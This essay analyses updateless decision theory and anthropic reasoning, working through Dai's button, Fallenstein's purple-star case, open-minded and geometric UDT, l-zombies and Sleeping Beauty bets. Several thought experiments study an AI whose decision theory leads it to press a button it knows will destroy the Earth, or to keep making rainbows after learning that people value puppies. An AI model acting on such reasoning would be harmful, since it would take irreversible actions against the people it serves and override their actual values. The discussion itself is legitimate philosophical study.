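Pressing the button in Dai's version does not violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because you haven't seen the coin. But the updateless calculation would be the same if Omega showed you that the coin fell heads, provided Omega had predicted what you would do after seeing it. A policy of pressing would still be worth H + F/2, and a policy of refusing (H + F)/2. Anyone who presses for Dai's reason must therefore be willing to press when she knows that doing so will destroy the Earth.

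### Commitment or rational choice

One could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it bears on rational choice. Everyone agrees that, before the coin lands, it would be good to commit to paying Omega. They also agree that, before Omega makes its prediction, it would be good to commit to taking the left-hand box, at least if burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars. On this view, updateless decision theory correctly describes which commitments are worth having, and CDT or EDT can still be the correct account of what it is rational to do.

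A person who thinks this way could make one general commitment today, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. If she kept it, she would pay Omega and take the box with the bomb, as an updateless chooser would. She would explain these choices as loyalty to her earlier self, without having to claim that burning to death was rational. People do something similar when they get out of bed because they told themselves the night before that they would.

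Defenders of the updateless theory reply that we study decision theory largely to learn how to make future decisions, and that we have to judge ways of deciding by the results we expect from them now. If we expect one way to turn out better than another, they see no sense in which the worse one could still be correct. If the two sides would act alike, they may disagree only about what to call "rational".

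However, they would not always act alike. The sweeping commitment is worth making because of games that have yet to begin, which gives someone who makes it today no reason to include the button. A follower of CDT or EDT would do better to make an exception for the button, and would not bind herself to press it even if she could. Dai's answer therefore requires the more ambitious view, on which it can be rational to follow a policy that nobody was ever in a position to adopt.

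## From which moment the policy should be chosen

Benja Fallenstein rejected this more ambitious view in a reply to Dai in April 2010. Fallenstein thought the best argument for updateless choice was that you would choose it for yourself. If you could decide today how you will make decisions, you would choose to be someone who pays Omega in a counterfactual mugging. Once you have lost the toss, following that policy is only "the best of the bad alternatives", since people who drop such policies do worse on average.

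This argument requires a past self who existed and stood to gain from the policy. You had such a self yesterday, but not a million years ago. Fallenstein therefore concluded that you should pay Omega if you didn't know the result of the toss when you first accepted the argument, and refuse if you already knew that you had lost. (Fallenstein had a change of mind in 2014 about whether one's own existence counts as evidence.)

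### A digit of pi and a purple star

Fallenstein altered the button case to bring out the disagreement. You build an AI, and Omega shows it a button. Omega explains that a million years ago it calculated a remote digit of pi, which the AI has no time to calculate. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether the AI would press the button. It destroyed the Earth at once if it predicted that the AI would refuse; otherwise, it spared the Earth and turned the star Alpha Centauri purple.

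| | The AI would press | The AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Even digit** | Alpha Centauri turns purple, and humanity survives. | Omega destroys the Earth a million years ago. |
| **Odd digit** | The AI presses today, and the device destroys the solar system. | Nothing happens, and humanity survives. |

Alpha Centauri is not purple and the Earth still exists, so neither outcome in the top row has happened. The digit is therefore odd, and pressing is certain to destroy the Earth.

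Whether you should build an AI that presses depends on when you build it. The past is again worth H = 1 and the future F = 99.

| When you build the AI | Chance that the digit is even | An AI that presses | An AI that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Omega acts** | 1/2 | H + F/2 = 50.5 | (H + F)/2 = 50 |
| **Today, knowing the star's color** | 0 | H = 1 | H + F = 100 |

The first row has the same values as Dai's original button, and in this case Fallenstein agreed with him. Someone alive two million years ago should build an AI that presses the button, even if the AI will know when it presses that doing so destroys humanity. To save humanity if the digit is even, she has to build an AI that would destroy humanity if the digit were odd.

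Someone building the AI today has no such reason, because she already knows that the only world in which an AI that presses does well is impossible. Fallenstein asked whether the AI should also press if Omega had used the first digit of pi, which is 3. Pressing would then be a bet that 3 is even, and hardly anyone would risk the Earth on that.

### Whether the builder may use what she sees

Fallenstein added the purple star after readers found a flaw in the first version, in which Omega left no trace if it predicted a press and the digit was even. Fallenstein had inferred that the digit was odd because the builder was alive. But the builder's survival rules out only an even digit combined with an AI that refuses to press. If her AI is going to press, she would be alive whatever the digit was. With the star added, she can tell that the digit is odd whichever AI she builds.

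One critic still denied that she could use this evidence, and offered a comparison. Omega, which is never wrong, tells you it has predicted that you will give it $100, and that it would have given you $100 if it had predicted you would refuse. The critic argued that you should be ready to refuse, even though you seem bound to pay, because otherwise you will be someone who pays. Now suppose Omega makes the prediction only if some unrelated fact is false. Your choice can't affect that fact, so the critic thought that learning whether it is true should not change what you do.

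The comparison shows why having a firm disposition before Omega makes its prediction is useful. Fallenstein accepted this, and it is the reason the builder of two million years ago should make an AI that presses. But the comparison doesn't show that today's builder should give her AI that disposition when she has ruled out the only world in which it would have helped.

Another critic argued that Omega's prediction already takes the builder's evidence into account. If Omega works out what an AI would do when built by a human who sees an ordinary star, the human in its calculation "sees" an ordinary star whether the digit is odd or even. Fallenstein replied that Omega could predict the AI accurately without simulating a conscious builder. A builder who really sees the star can then conclude that she is not part of the calculation, though she could not be so sure if Omega simulated her in full.

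Dai asked the more practical question of how to build an AI that refuses, if we want one. He wrote the case as a short program. If the digit is even, the program checks what the AI would do on being shown the button and told that Alpha Centauri does not look purple. If the AI would press the button, the program turns the star purple, and otherwise it destroys the Earth. If the digit is odd, the program lets a million years pass and gives the AI the same message. It then destroys the Earth if the AI presses the button, and otherwise lets the universe continue.

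An updateless AI that gives each digit probability 1/2 will press. Dai noted that it would refuse if it thought a future under a purple star was worth nothing. Pressing would then be worth H/2 = 0.5 and refusing (H + F)/2 = 50. Fallenstein preferred to change the AI's beliefs by building in the information that this program does not produce a purple star. The AI could then infer from the Earth's survival that the digit is odd. Changing its beliefs seems safer than changing its values, since an AI that doesn't care about people under a purple star might treat them badly in some other situation.

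### Mathematical coins

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin in Nesov's counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, which, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out differently. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and may pay $10,000 if it is odd.

He was answering the suggestion that someone who can compute the digit wins either way. Suppose your rule is to work out the digit and pay only if it is odd. If it is even, you keep your $100. If it is odd, Omega goes through your reasoning, finds that you would pay, and gives you $10,000. Nesov replied that Omega should ask what you would do if the digit were even. Omega could treat your mind as a program, find the part that works out whether the digit is odd, and replace its answer with "no". The altered program does not pay, so you get nothing.

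A commenter asked what Omega should do if the question concerned the number 1 instead of a remote digit of pi. So much of our reasoning depends on 1 being odd that there is no obvious part to replace. The commenter concluded that what you would do "if 1 was even" has no objective answer, and neither does what you would do if a digit of pi were different, because both depend on how Omega happens to work. But what you would do if someone told you that the digit was even does have an objective answer, because Omega can run your program with that message as input. Dai's program also uses the AI's response to a message, so it avoids the problem.

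*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that has to write a successor, which will face a mugging based on the millionth digit of pi. The first AI can't compute the digit, but the successor can. To the first AI, the choice is like a bet on a fair coin with the usual stakes, so it writes a successor that pays. Once the successor computes that the digit is even, paying looks to it like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4. To never regret its instructions, the successor must keep giving weight to worlds that it can prove impossible.

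Some readers replied that the case is not well defined, since nobody can correctly verify that an odd digit is even. Another saw no difference between mathematical and ordinary ignorance, and imagined a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until you solve the problem, not knowing the answer feels just like not knowing what is in the safe. A third reader thought the successor should refuse to pay, because a mathematical discovery reveals which worlds were possible, whereas an ordinary observation reveals which of those worlds the successor is in.

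Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is difficult too. If you are certain of the axioms and see everything that follows from them, you must give every claim about a digit of pi probability 0 or 1. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one attempt to allow probabilities in between. The method gives each complete theory of mathematics a "quality", the chance that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen test of consistency. It has difficulty with the question of what an agent would do if a digit were different.

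This limits what we can conclude about Dai's case from Fallenstein's. A perfect reasoner who lived before the universe began could still be unsure how a coin would land, and could favor pressing for that reason. The same reasoner would know every digit of pi, and would tell the AI to refuse. An adviser would recommend pressing in Fallenstein's case only if they had limited knowledge of mathematics as well as no knowledge of history. Someone could therefore agree with Fallenstein about the digit and with Dai about the coin.

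### How far back to go

*Disentangling Four Motivations for Acting in Accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) uses "Son of X" for an agent who followed theory X until she could rewrite herself. At that first opportunity, she committed to the policies that X recommended given her beliefs at the time. A follower of EDT who did this on Monday will pay Omega if she loses a coin toss on Tuesday, but one who first did it on Wednesday, after hearing the result, will not. On Thursday, the two agents may have the same values and information and still disagree about whether to pay.

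This makes Fallenstein's starting point look arbitrary. Choosing the policy from an earlier moment removes more of these disagreements, and choosing it from before every observation removes them all. But earlier probabilities are based on less evidence, and an agent who keeps using them gives up more for worlds she now knows are not real. Fallenstein admitted that starting from the day of self-modification was less elegant, but thought it more likely to succeed in the worlds we can't yet rule out.

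In a comment under *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT*, Dai wrote that he was still unsure whether we should "freeze" our values or "rewind" them. He accepted that freezing could mean becoming updateless starting from the beliefs we hold when we change ourselves, which is close to Fallenstein's proposal.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how costly a fixed starting point can become. Omega asks you for $100 after a coin toss, and you pay. A week later it asks again because of the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid you $10,000 in each week when you would have given it $100. By the original odds, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. Demski expects many people who happily paid at first to feel foolish by then. He suggests that those who wouldn't should imagine Omega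 using a digit of pi instead of a coin.

He also describes Lizard World, a case in which, before learning anything, you thought it equally likely that you would end up on Earth or in a world of lizards. The lizards give a reward worth, say, $1 million to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. You are now on Earth, and Omega has asked you for $100. By your first probabilities, refusing gains $500,000 on average from the lizards, while paying gains only $2,475 from the ordinary mugging. You should therefore refuse, even though you now know that the lizards don't exist.

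This problem arises even if nobody believes in lizards, because an agent who can learn about many kinds of world has to begin by giving some probability to many strange ones. If she never updates, any of them may keep influencing her choices. Demski therefore thinks that the usual claim that updateless agents pay Omega rests on the unstated assumption that their initial probabilities include nothing important besides Omega's game.

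Demski imagines a critic who objects that an agent has no better guide than her own probabilities, so if those probabilities imply that she should consider the lizards, she has a good reason to. He answers that people can reasonably trust beliefs other than their present ones. Alice may think that Bob knows more than she does, or that she will know more tomorrow, without yet knowing what Bob thinks or what she will learn. The agent therefore has a good reason to consider the lizards only if her initial probabilities deserve her trust.

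### When an agent endorses its successors

We might be able to choose a starting point by asking which agents would be content to stay as they are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies this question mathematically. In the paper's terms, an agent at one time trusts an agent at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent who has them would not want to change them later, so that they repeat through time like tiles. CDT does not tile, because an agent who follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rather become one who takes one box.

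Their simplest theorem is that an updateless agent, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if the world is fair. In a fair world, two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility. Such a world may punish an agent for walking east, but not for the programming language the agent was written in. For any policy that includes self-rewriting, some other policy leads to the same behavior without it, so the two are equally good.

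Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. An agent who settles everything in one calculation has no later self whose judgement it needs to trust, and no realistic agent could plan for every situation in advance. They therefore turn to Dai's first version of the theory, in which the agent chooses one action at a time. They then have to rule out the coordination failures that led Dai to abandon that version. The proof is easy if they assume that the agent never has such failures, but most of the conclusion then comes from the assumption.

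In their most ambitious theorem, the agent knows how its later self will decide but not what it will decide. Each act of self-modification may change only one later response. The agent must also be able to judge how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they regard it as a serious weakness in the result.

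These theorems don't settle the dispute between Dai and Fallenstein, because they assume the agent uses the same prior probabilities throughout. An AI that starts from today's beliefs can satisfy the assumptions, and so can one that starts from beliefs a million years old. Each will be content with its successors, although one refuses to press and the other destroys the Earth. Contentment with one's successors may be a reason to keep a prior, but it doesn't determine which prior to start with.

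The problem is worse for mathematical beliefs. Demski and colleagues consider agents who use logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them through further thought. Such an agent's earliest probabilities can be almost arbitrary, because it hasn't had time to think, so they would be a poor basis for choosing a policy.

They suggest that an agent should act as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage, and illustrate this with another mugging. Omega uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. It asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. Before the real toss, it lets you watch 18 practice tosses. Suppose they all land heads. The chance of heads on the real toss is then 19/20.

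- If Omega pays on tails according to what you would have done after seeing these same 18 tosses, then paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. You should refuse.
- If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to your overall chance of handing over the $10, counting every series of practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay. The chance of seeing 18 heads was 1/19. Agreeing to pay in that case adds ½ × 1/19 × $100 ≈ $2.63 to your prospects and costs 1/19 × 0.95 × $10 = $0.50.

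An updateless agent uses the practice tosses if Omega's prediction takes them into account, and otherwise ignores them. The authors would like an agent to treat mathematical discoveries the same way, but they have not yet found conditions that guarantee it. It is not even clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

### Priors that can change

An agent might also judge policies from the earlier moment but with corrected probabilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents who discover a possibility they had never considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability she should have assigned to the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under the corrected probabilities. She does not update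 on anything else she has learned.

Their example is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice is one driver, and the other predicts her perfectly. If she is someone who never swerves, he swerves and she gets 0. She gets −1 if she swerves when he keeps going, and −10 if they crash. Alice therefore plans never to swerve. Then the other driver keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a madman who never swerves, whatever he predicts.

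If Alice should have given madmen a probability of p, never swerving was worth −10p and swerving was worth −1, so she should now swerve if p is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice would crash into the madman, but a sane driver can exploit an open-minded Alice by keeping going just to make her consider that he might be mad. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be best by the corrected probabilities and also always prevent this kind of exploitation. They prefer the rule that is best by those probabilities, even though other people can sometimes exploit it.

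Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes a different correction, prompted by AI systems that have to learn what people value. Suppose we think people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and an AI will find out which soon after we switch it on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if we value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if we value puppies. Suppose also that we care just as much about what the AI would have made in the world where our values were different. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if we value rainbows and nothing if we value puppies, for an average of 100. Making whatever people turn out to value averages only 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that we value puppies.

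Demski would have the AI choose as if each hypothesis had a representative in a negotiation. If the representatives reach no agreement, the AI does what an ordinary updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the representatives' gains over that fallback. This rules out making rainbows everywhere, which would give the puppy hypothesis 0 instead of the 90 it gets from the fallback.

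In Fallenstein's case, this method favors refusing to press, because pressing would take the whole future, F, from the representative of the odd digit and give nothing in return. At Dai's original button, pressing gives H to the representative of heads and takes nothing from the representative of tails, so neither has any reason to object. But the representative of tails gains nothing either, so the product is zero whether or not the AI presses, and the formula ranks the two choices equally. Demski acknowledges a similar problem when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, because no policy can then benefit both.

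In a comment on Demski's post, one reader defended making rainbows everywhere. The reader argued that if we really care equally about both worlds, it doesn't matter which one we are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this is right if the even odds reflect what we want, but not if they reflect our ignorance of what we want. In the second case, the AI could do better by our true values, and it would be a mistake to let our initial ignorance prevent that.

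In a December 2025 comment on Demski's earlier essay, Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks an agent should keep its prior about the physical world but learn about logic and mathematics from experience, since no agent can learn everything while still acting for the sake of worlds it has ruled out. On this view, an AI could still press Dai's button because of how a coin might have landed, but it would refuse in Fallenstein's case once it had learned that the digit was odd.

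## Treating one's own existence as evidence

The builder in Fallenstein's purple-star case could look at the sky to find out whether Omega's digit was odd. At Dai's original button, a follower of EDT has only her own existence as evidence. She infers from it that if she refuses to press, the coin must have landed tails. The survivor in the five-year case reasons similarly about the throw. We still need to ask whether this inference is sound, and whether it should guide a choice that Omega has already predicted.

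### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Philosophers call inferences from one's own existence anthropic. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, in room 1. On tails, it creates two identical people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. The rooms look the same from inside, and you wake up in one of them. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the two standard ways of answering:

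- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary probability of each world you might be in, then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world.
- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist.

| | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 | Chance of heads once you learn you are in room 1 |
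|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| **SIA** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An answer of 1/2 seems right both before and after you learn your room, but you can't give it both times if you update in the ordinary way.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) differ over how surprising it is that you exist at all. *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* calculates how likely your evidence is in a given world by multiplying the chance that you exist there by the share of observers there who have your evidence. This gives SSA if you were certain to exist in any world with the right conditions, and SIA if your chance of existing rises with the number of observers.

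SSA also needs a reference class, which is the group of observers you might have been. Let n be the number of observers in a world who have exactly your evidence, and N the number of all observers there. To update, you multiply the world's prior probability by

- n under SIA;
- n/N under SSA, if the reference class includes every observer;
- 1 under SSA if the class includes only observers with your evidence and there is at least one of them, or 0 if there are none.

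We can apply these to the button, assuming Omega is perfect and only one person ever faces it. If you are going to refuse, nobody faces the button after heads, so n is 0 and every version rules heads out. If you are going to press, n is 1 after either heads or tails. SIA and the narrow version of SSA then leave heads and tails equally likely. The broad version favors heads, because history then ends today, which makes N smaller. With 99 future people for every past one, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails.

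As before, the value of human history so far is H = 1 and the value of the future is F = 99. For a follower of EDT, pressing is worth 50.5 under SIA and about 2 under broad SSA, while refusing is worth 100 under either. She refuses under both assumptions, so choosing between them doesn't settle Dai's case. Dai would drop both. In *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, he blames such reasoning for the view that a late filter is worse news than an early one.

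### Two ways to build updating into a choice

In February 2014, Fallenstein tried to add this kind of updating to the updateless formula by including a number m(w, policy), which is 1 if you come to face the choice in world w when you have that policy, and 0 otherwise. Fallenstein considered two rules that use this number.

Naive Bayesian decision theory conditions on facing the choice, given the policy under consideration. You pick the policy with the highest

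sum of P(w) × m(w, policy) × U(w, policy), divided by the sum of P(w) × m(w, policy).

In pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, you leave out the division. You keep the prior probabilities but count every world in which you don't face the choice as worth 0. This amounts to setting k, the constant from the discussion of selfish values, to 0.

If your policy has no influence on whether you face the choice, you divide by the same number for every policy. The two rules then rank policies identically, and both amount to ordinary updating. At the button they come apart:

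| Policy | Naive rule | Pseudo-Bayesian rule | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | H + F/2 | H + F/2 | H + F/2 |
| **Refuse** | H + F | (H + F)/2 | (H + F)/2 |

Someone who uses the naive rule refuses if the future is worth having, as a follower of EDT does. Someone who uses the pseudo-Bayesian rule presses if H is positive, which is also the updateless answer.

This agreement depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale. A utility scale has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every outcome shouldn't change anyone's choice. We have been counting a world in which the Earth perished a million years ago as 0. Suppose we subtract 100 from everything, so that the best outcome is worth 0 and the early catastrophe is worth −100. With H = 1 and F = 99, the table becomes

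| Policy | Naive rule | Pseudo-Bayesian rule | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | −49.5 | −49.5 | −49.5 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 | −50 |

The naive and updateless choosers do what they did before, but the pseudo-Bayesian chooser now refuses. She still values her absence at 0, which used to be as bad as the early catastrophe and is now as good as the best outcome.

Fallenstein objected that ordinary updating doesn't use a utility for not existing, so a rule that requires one can't just be updating in another form.

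Dai wondered about a compromise in which you care less about worlds without you but don't ignore them. In a counterfactual mugging where you risk $100 for an equal chance of $101, an updateless chooser pays, while someone who discounts the other world by even a few percent refuses. But if we apply the discount by multiplying the utility of worlds without you by some fraction, the choice also depends on where we set zero on the utility scale. If the early catastrophe has utility 0, you press whatever the fraction is, but if it has utility −100, you press only if the fraction is above 0.99.

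### A button that saves nobody

Fallenstein then described a case in which both rules seem to give the wrong answer. Omega put you into suspension in 2014, wakes you in 2100, and hands you a button that does nothing except hurt you if you press it. Omega explains that it offers you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has irreversibly wiped itself out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, it would have woken you without offering the button.

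Suppose humanity's survival has a value of 1000 and the harm to you has a value of −1. Suppose also that humanity had an even chance of surviving and that Omega errs one time in 100. Then humanity has almost always survived if someone presses and perished if someone refuses.

| Policy | Naive rule | Pseudo-Bayesian rule | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0.99 × 1000 − 1 = 989 | 494.5 | 499.5 |
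| **Refuse** | 0.01 × 1000 = 10 | 5 | 500 |

Under both updating rules you press the button, as though hurting yourself could save humanity. But humanity's chance of survival was one half whatever you were going to do. Your policy affects only the situation in which Omega hands you the button and whether you get hurt. The updateless chooser refuses to press because she counts all the worlds, including those in which she never sees a button.

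Dropping the division doesn't change how the policies compare here. Each policy gives you the same overall chance of being offered the button, one half, so the pseudo-Bayesian figures are all half the naive ones.

One reader thought pressing still sounded right, at least for anyone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied by asking what you would commit to before the story began. In Newcomb's problem you would commit to taking only the opaque box, because Omega would then fill it, but here you would commit to refusing to press, because a commitment to press would do nothing for humanity.

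Fallenstein also considered a third way of updating, which discards a world only if no policy would have you face the choice there. This rule gives the right answer in the 2100 case, where each world contains you with the button under one policy or the other. At Dai's button it leads you to press, since you would exist after heads if you were going to press. But it makes your choice depend on which options we list, because adding an option that nobody would ever take might bring a discarded world back into the calculation. Fallenstein thought this too ad hoc and concluded that trying to update in such cases was hopeless.

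That conclusion is too strong. A CDT follower can take the offer of the button as evidence about humanity and still refuse, because humanity's fate is already fixed and pressing would only hurt her. The problem comes from combining updating with EDT, which lets an agent treat pressing as good news about something she can't affect. The case therefore counts against an EDT follower's reason for refusing to press Dai's button, but not against a CDT follower's reason, which is that pressing might destroy the Earth.

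### People who never exist

By 2014, Fallenstein had abandoned the 2010 reply to Dai and agreed with him that pressing was the right choice, probably even in the purple-star case (though this was nothing to be glad about). The reasons were the failure of the updating rules and an argument about people who could have existed but don't.

Fallenstein calls such a person an l-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie". We can think of an l-zombie as a computer program that would reproduce a person's every thought if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. Fallenstein assumes that the program produces no conscious experience unless a physical process runs it. If someone did run it, the resulting person would think "I have experiences, so I exist", just as you do.

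You might try to rule out being an l-zombie by inferring from your experiences that you exist. If you refused to make this inference, you would have to conclude that you almost certainly don't exist, since in a small universe far more people are possible than actual. Fallenstein was unwilling to accept that conclusion. If everyone instead makes the inference, everyone who actually has the thought is right. An l-zombie would be wrong, but the mistake seems harmless because no l-zombie exists to make it.

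Treating your own existence as evidence stops being harmless once a predictor responds to what you would have done. Suppose Omega's coin landed heads and Omega predicts that you would refuse to press. It destroys the Earth, so you never exist. You would have refused because you would have reasoned, "I exist, so the Earth survived, so if I refuse, the coin fell tails." Nobody ever went through this reasoning, yet Omega destroyed the Earth because you would have. You can't make only the real version of you update, because the real and predicted versions think the same way. Fallenstein concluded that you should choose as if you didn't know that you exist, while continuing to believe that you do.

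Some readers objected that a program nobody runs has no output, just as a calculator that is never switched on never displays the sum of 6 and 9. One reply was that a remote digit of pi has a value even if nobody calculates it, and that we can talk about a program's output in the same sense. The critics answered that the digit is the same whether or not anyone calculates it, but a program produces no output until someone runs it.

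This objection need not defeat the argument, which requires only the claim that you would have refused. Dai's cases already depend on claims of this kind, and so does ordinary statistics, as when researchers ask how much a field would have yielded with a different fertilizer.

Omega can also predict your choice without running the program that would make you conscious, as Fallenstein noted in the purple-star case. If you have seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess without running it that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000. Omega might similarly predict your choice from what you have written about decision theory. In the button case it would need other evidence, since it made its prediction a million years before you could write anything.

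Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, because the universe may be so large that every possible person exists somewhere. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein argued that this would strengthen the case against updating, since the people whose choices matter in the other possibilities would then be real.

The argument explains how someone's way of choosing can matter in a world where she never exists. It explains less well why someone who knows she exists should care about that world, so it doesn't answer Hanson's objection.

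### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The same dispute arises in a version of Newcomb's problem where nobody's existence is at stake. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega puts $1 million in one of them if and only if it predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it full. Once you see the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000, so followers of CDT and EDT alike take both.

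Suppose Omega is right 99 times in 100, and that you would take the $1,000 if you found the other box empty. Taking only the other box when it is full is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for always taking both, as in the original problem.

Seeing the million here is like existing in the button problem. If you would take both boxes on seeing them full, Omega usually leaves one empty. Fallenstein's argument therefore applies here too, because Omega responds to what the version of you who sees a full box would do, even though that version usually doesn't exist.

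A bad policy usually harms a living person, who finds an empty box and may wish she had been more predictable in her restraint. But if Omega destroyed the Earth a million years ago, nobody is alive to regret the policy. That outcome counts against refusing only if we think it matters that people who might have lived never did.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Followers of EDT who update on their own existence face another objection, which doesn't involve a predictor. Experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and put a woman called Sleeping Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, after making her forget Monday. She can't tell the days apart, so the two awakenings after tails are like the two rooms. Under SIA, when she wakes, she assigns heads a probability of 1/3.

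DiGiovanni describes a pair of bets, due to the philosopher R. Briggs, that exploits her. With convenient amounts filled in, they pay as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on Sunday** | +$17 | −$14 |
| **Bet on each awakening** | −$19 | +$6, twice |
| **Total** | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday the first bet has an expected value of $1.50, so she accepts it. When she wakes, she reasons that after tails she will make the same choice on both days and win $12 altogether. This makes the second bet worth 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 ≈ $1.67, and she accepts it too. Together, the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails. On the usual diagnosis, her mistake is to count the second awakening twice, once to make tails more probable and again to double her winnings.

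*SUDT* gives a case in which a lot can depend on this. Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to name a side of the coin, and if it lands tails, Omega asks one person at random. Humanity survives only if everyone Omega asks names the side that came up.

If Omega asks you, heads is about 1000 times as likely as tails, because after tails it would almost certainly have asked someone else. You also expect the others to reason as you do, so you say "heads", as they all would. Humanity then survives only if the coin landed heads. This way of choosing gives humanity a 1 in 1000 chance of survival, while a policy of saying "tails" gives it a 999 in 1000 chance.

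A commenter suggested that, in a variant with copies of one person, you should take only your share of the responsibility for a joint decision. If you divide the benefit of a correct answer after heads by a million, "tails" is again the better answer, by about 999 to 1. But someone who follows EDT has no obvious reason to divide the benefit, since she takes her own answer as evidence of what everyone else will say.

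### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts both EDT and anthropic updating, and thinks the losses don't show a mistake. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she has no new evidence and sees that the two bets together lose money, so under EDT she should commit to refusing the later one. If she can't commit, or didn't, she wakes up with good reason to think the coin landed tails, and should bet accordingly. She can no longer choose the plan that would have looked best on Sunday.

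Critics reply that a belief is hardly worth having if you would commit yourself not to act on it. DiGiovanni answers that Beauty does act on her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make, and she has none if an earlier commitment has already settled what she will do.

He also objects to choosing beliefs because they lead to better bets. On that approach, you should stop updating on your existence if you follow EDT but may continue if you follow CDT. If you are unsure which theory is right, your opinion of how the coin landed would have to depend on your confidence in each. It would also depend on whether you care about the other people in your position, and it is hard to see why being selfish should make the coin more likely to have landed tails.

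Refusing to update doesn't always prevent losses either. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, God picks one of ten people at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails everyone does. In one version, each person in red may take a bet that pays $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A selfish person who doesn't treat her jacket as evidence values the bet at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. But before she knew her jacket's color, a policy of accepting was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25, because on heads she had only a 1/10 chance of being offered the bet.

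DiGiovanni extends his defence to cases in which EDT recommends what looks like managing the news. In XOR blackmail, a perfect predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if either a disaster has struck and you won't pay, or no disaster has struck and you will. This has the same structure as Fallenstein's 2100 case. DiGiovanni points out that once you have the letter, you can't refuse to pay and then find that there was no disaster. He adds that followers of EDT can commit beforehand not to pay. By the same reasoning, you should commit in 2014 to refusing Omega's button, but if you didn't make that commitment, you should press it in 2100. This is consistent but means accepting an injury that helps nobody, which was Fallenstein's complaint.

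At Dai's button, where nobody could have made a commitment, his view implies that you should refuse to press.

Dai doubted this in the comments, arguing that agents who expect to do better by not updating will rewrite themselves to stop updating, as will any agents they create, until almost nobody in the universe updates. Dai found it strange that the correct way to reason should be so rare. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would have stopped updating because their predecessors bound them to, and nobody had bound him.

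Dai then asked why people who decide to stop updating should start from the beliefs they have that day. They might think that they would have made the same resolution at 15 had they understood the arguments, and that they can now correct the oversight by acting as if they had made it then. DiGiovanni saw no oversight from his present point of view. He accepted that his younger self might have wanted him to ignore what he has since learned, but his present self is the one making the choice.

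### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong tries to avoid the dispute by working out what to do without first deciding how likely each world is given that you exist. He observes that someone who uses EDT with SSA generally makes the same decisions as someone who uses CDT with SIA, so we can't tell from a person's bets which probabilities she assigns.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks what price x she would have wanted her later selves to pay.

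- If she cares about their total winnings, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x, so they should buy at any price below about 67p.
- If she counts each awakening as a separate person and cares about the average winnings, buying is worth ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, so they should buy below 50p.

These prices match the chances of tails under SIA and SSA, but Beauty reaches them using only the coin's ordinary odds and her own values. If she combined EDT with SIA and cared about the total, she would pay up to 80p, and she would lose money on average at any price above 67p.

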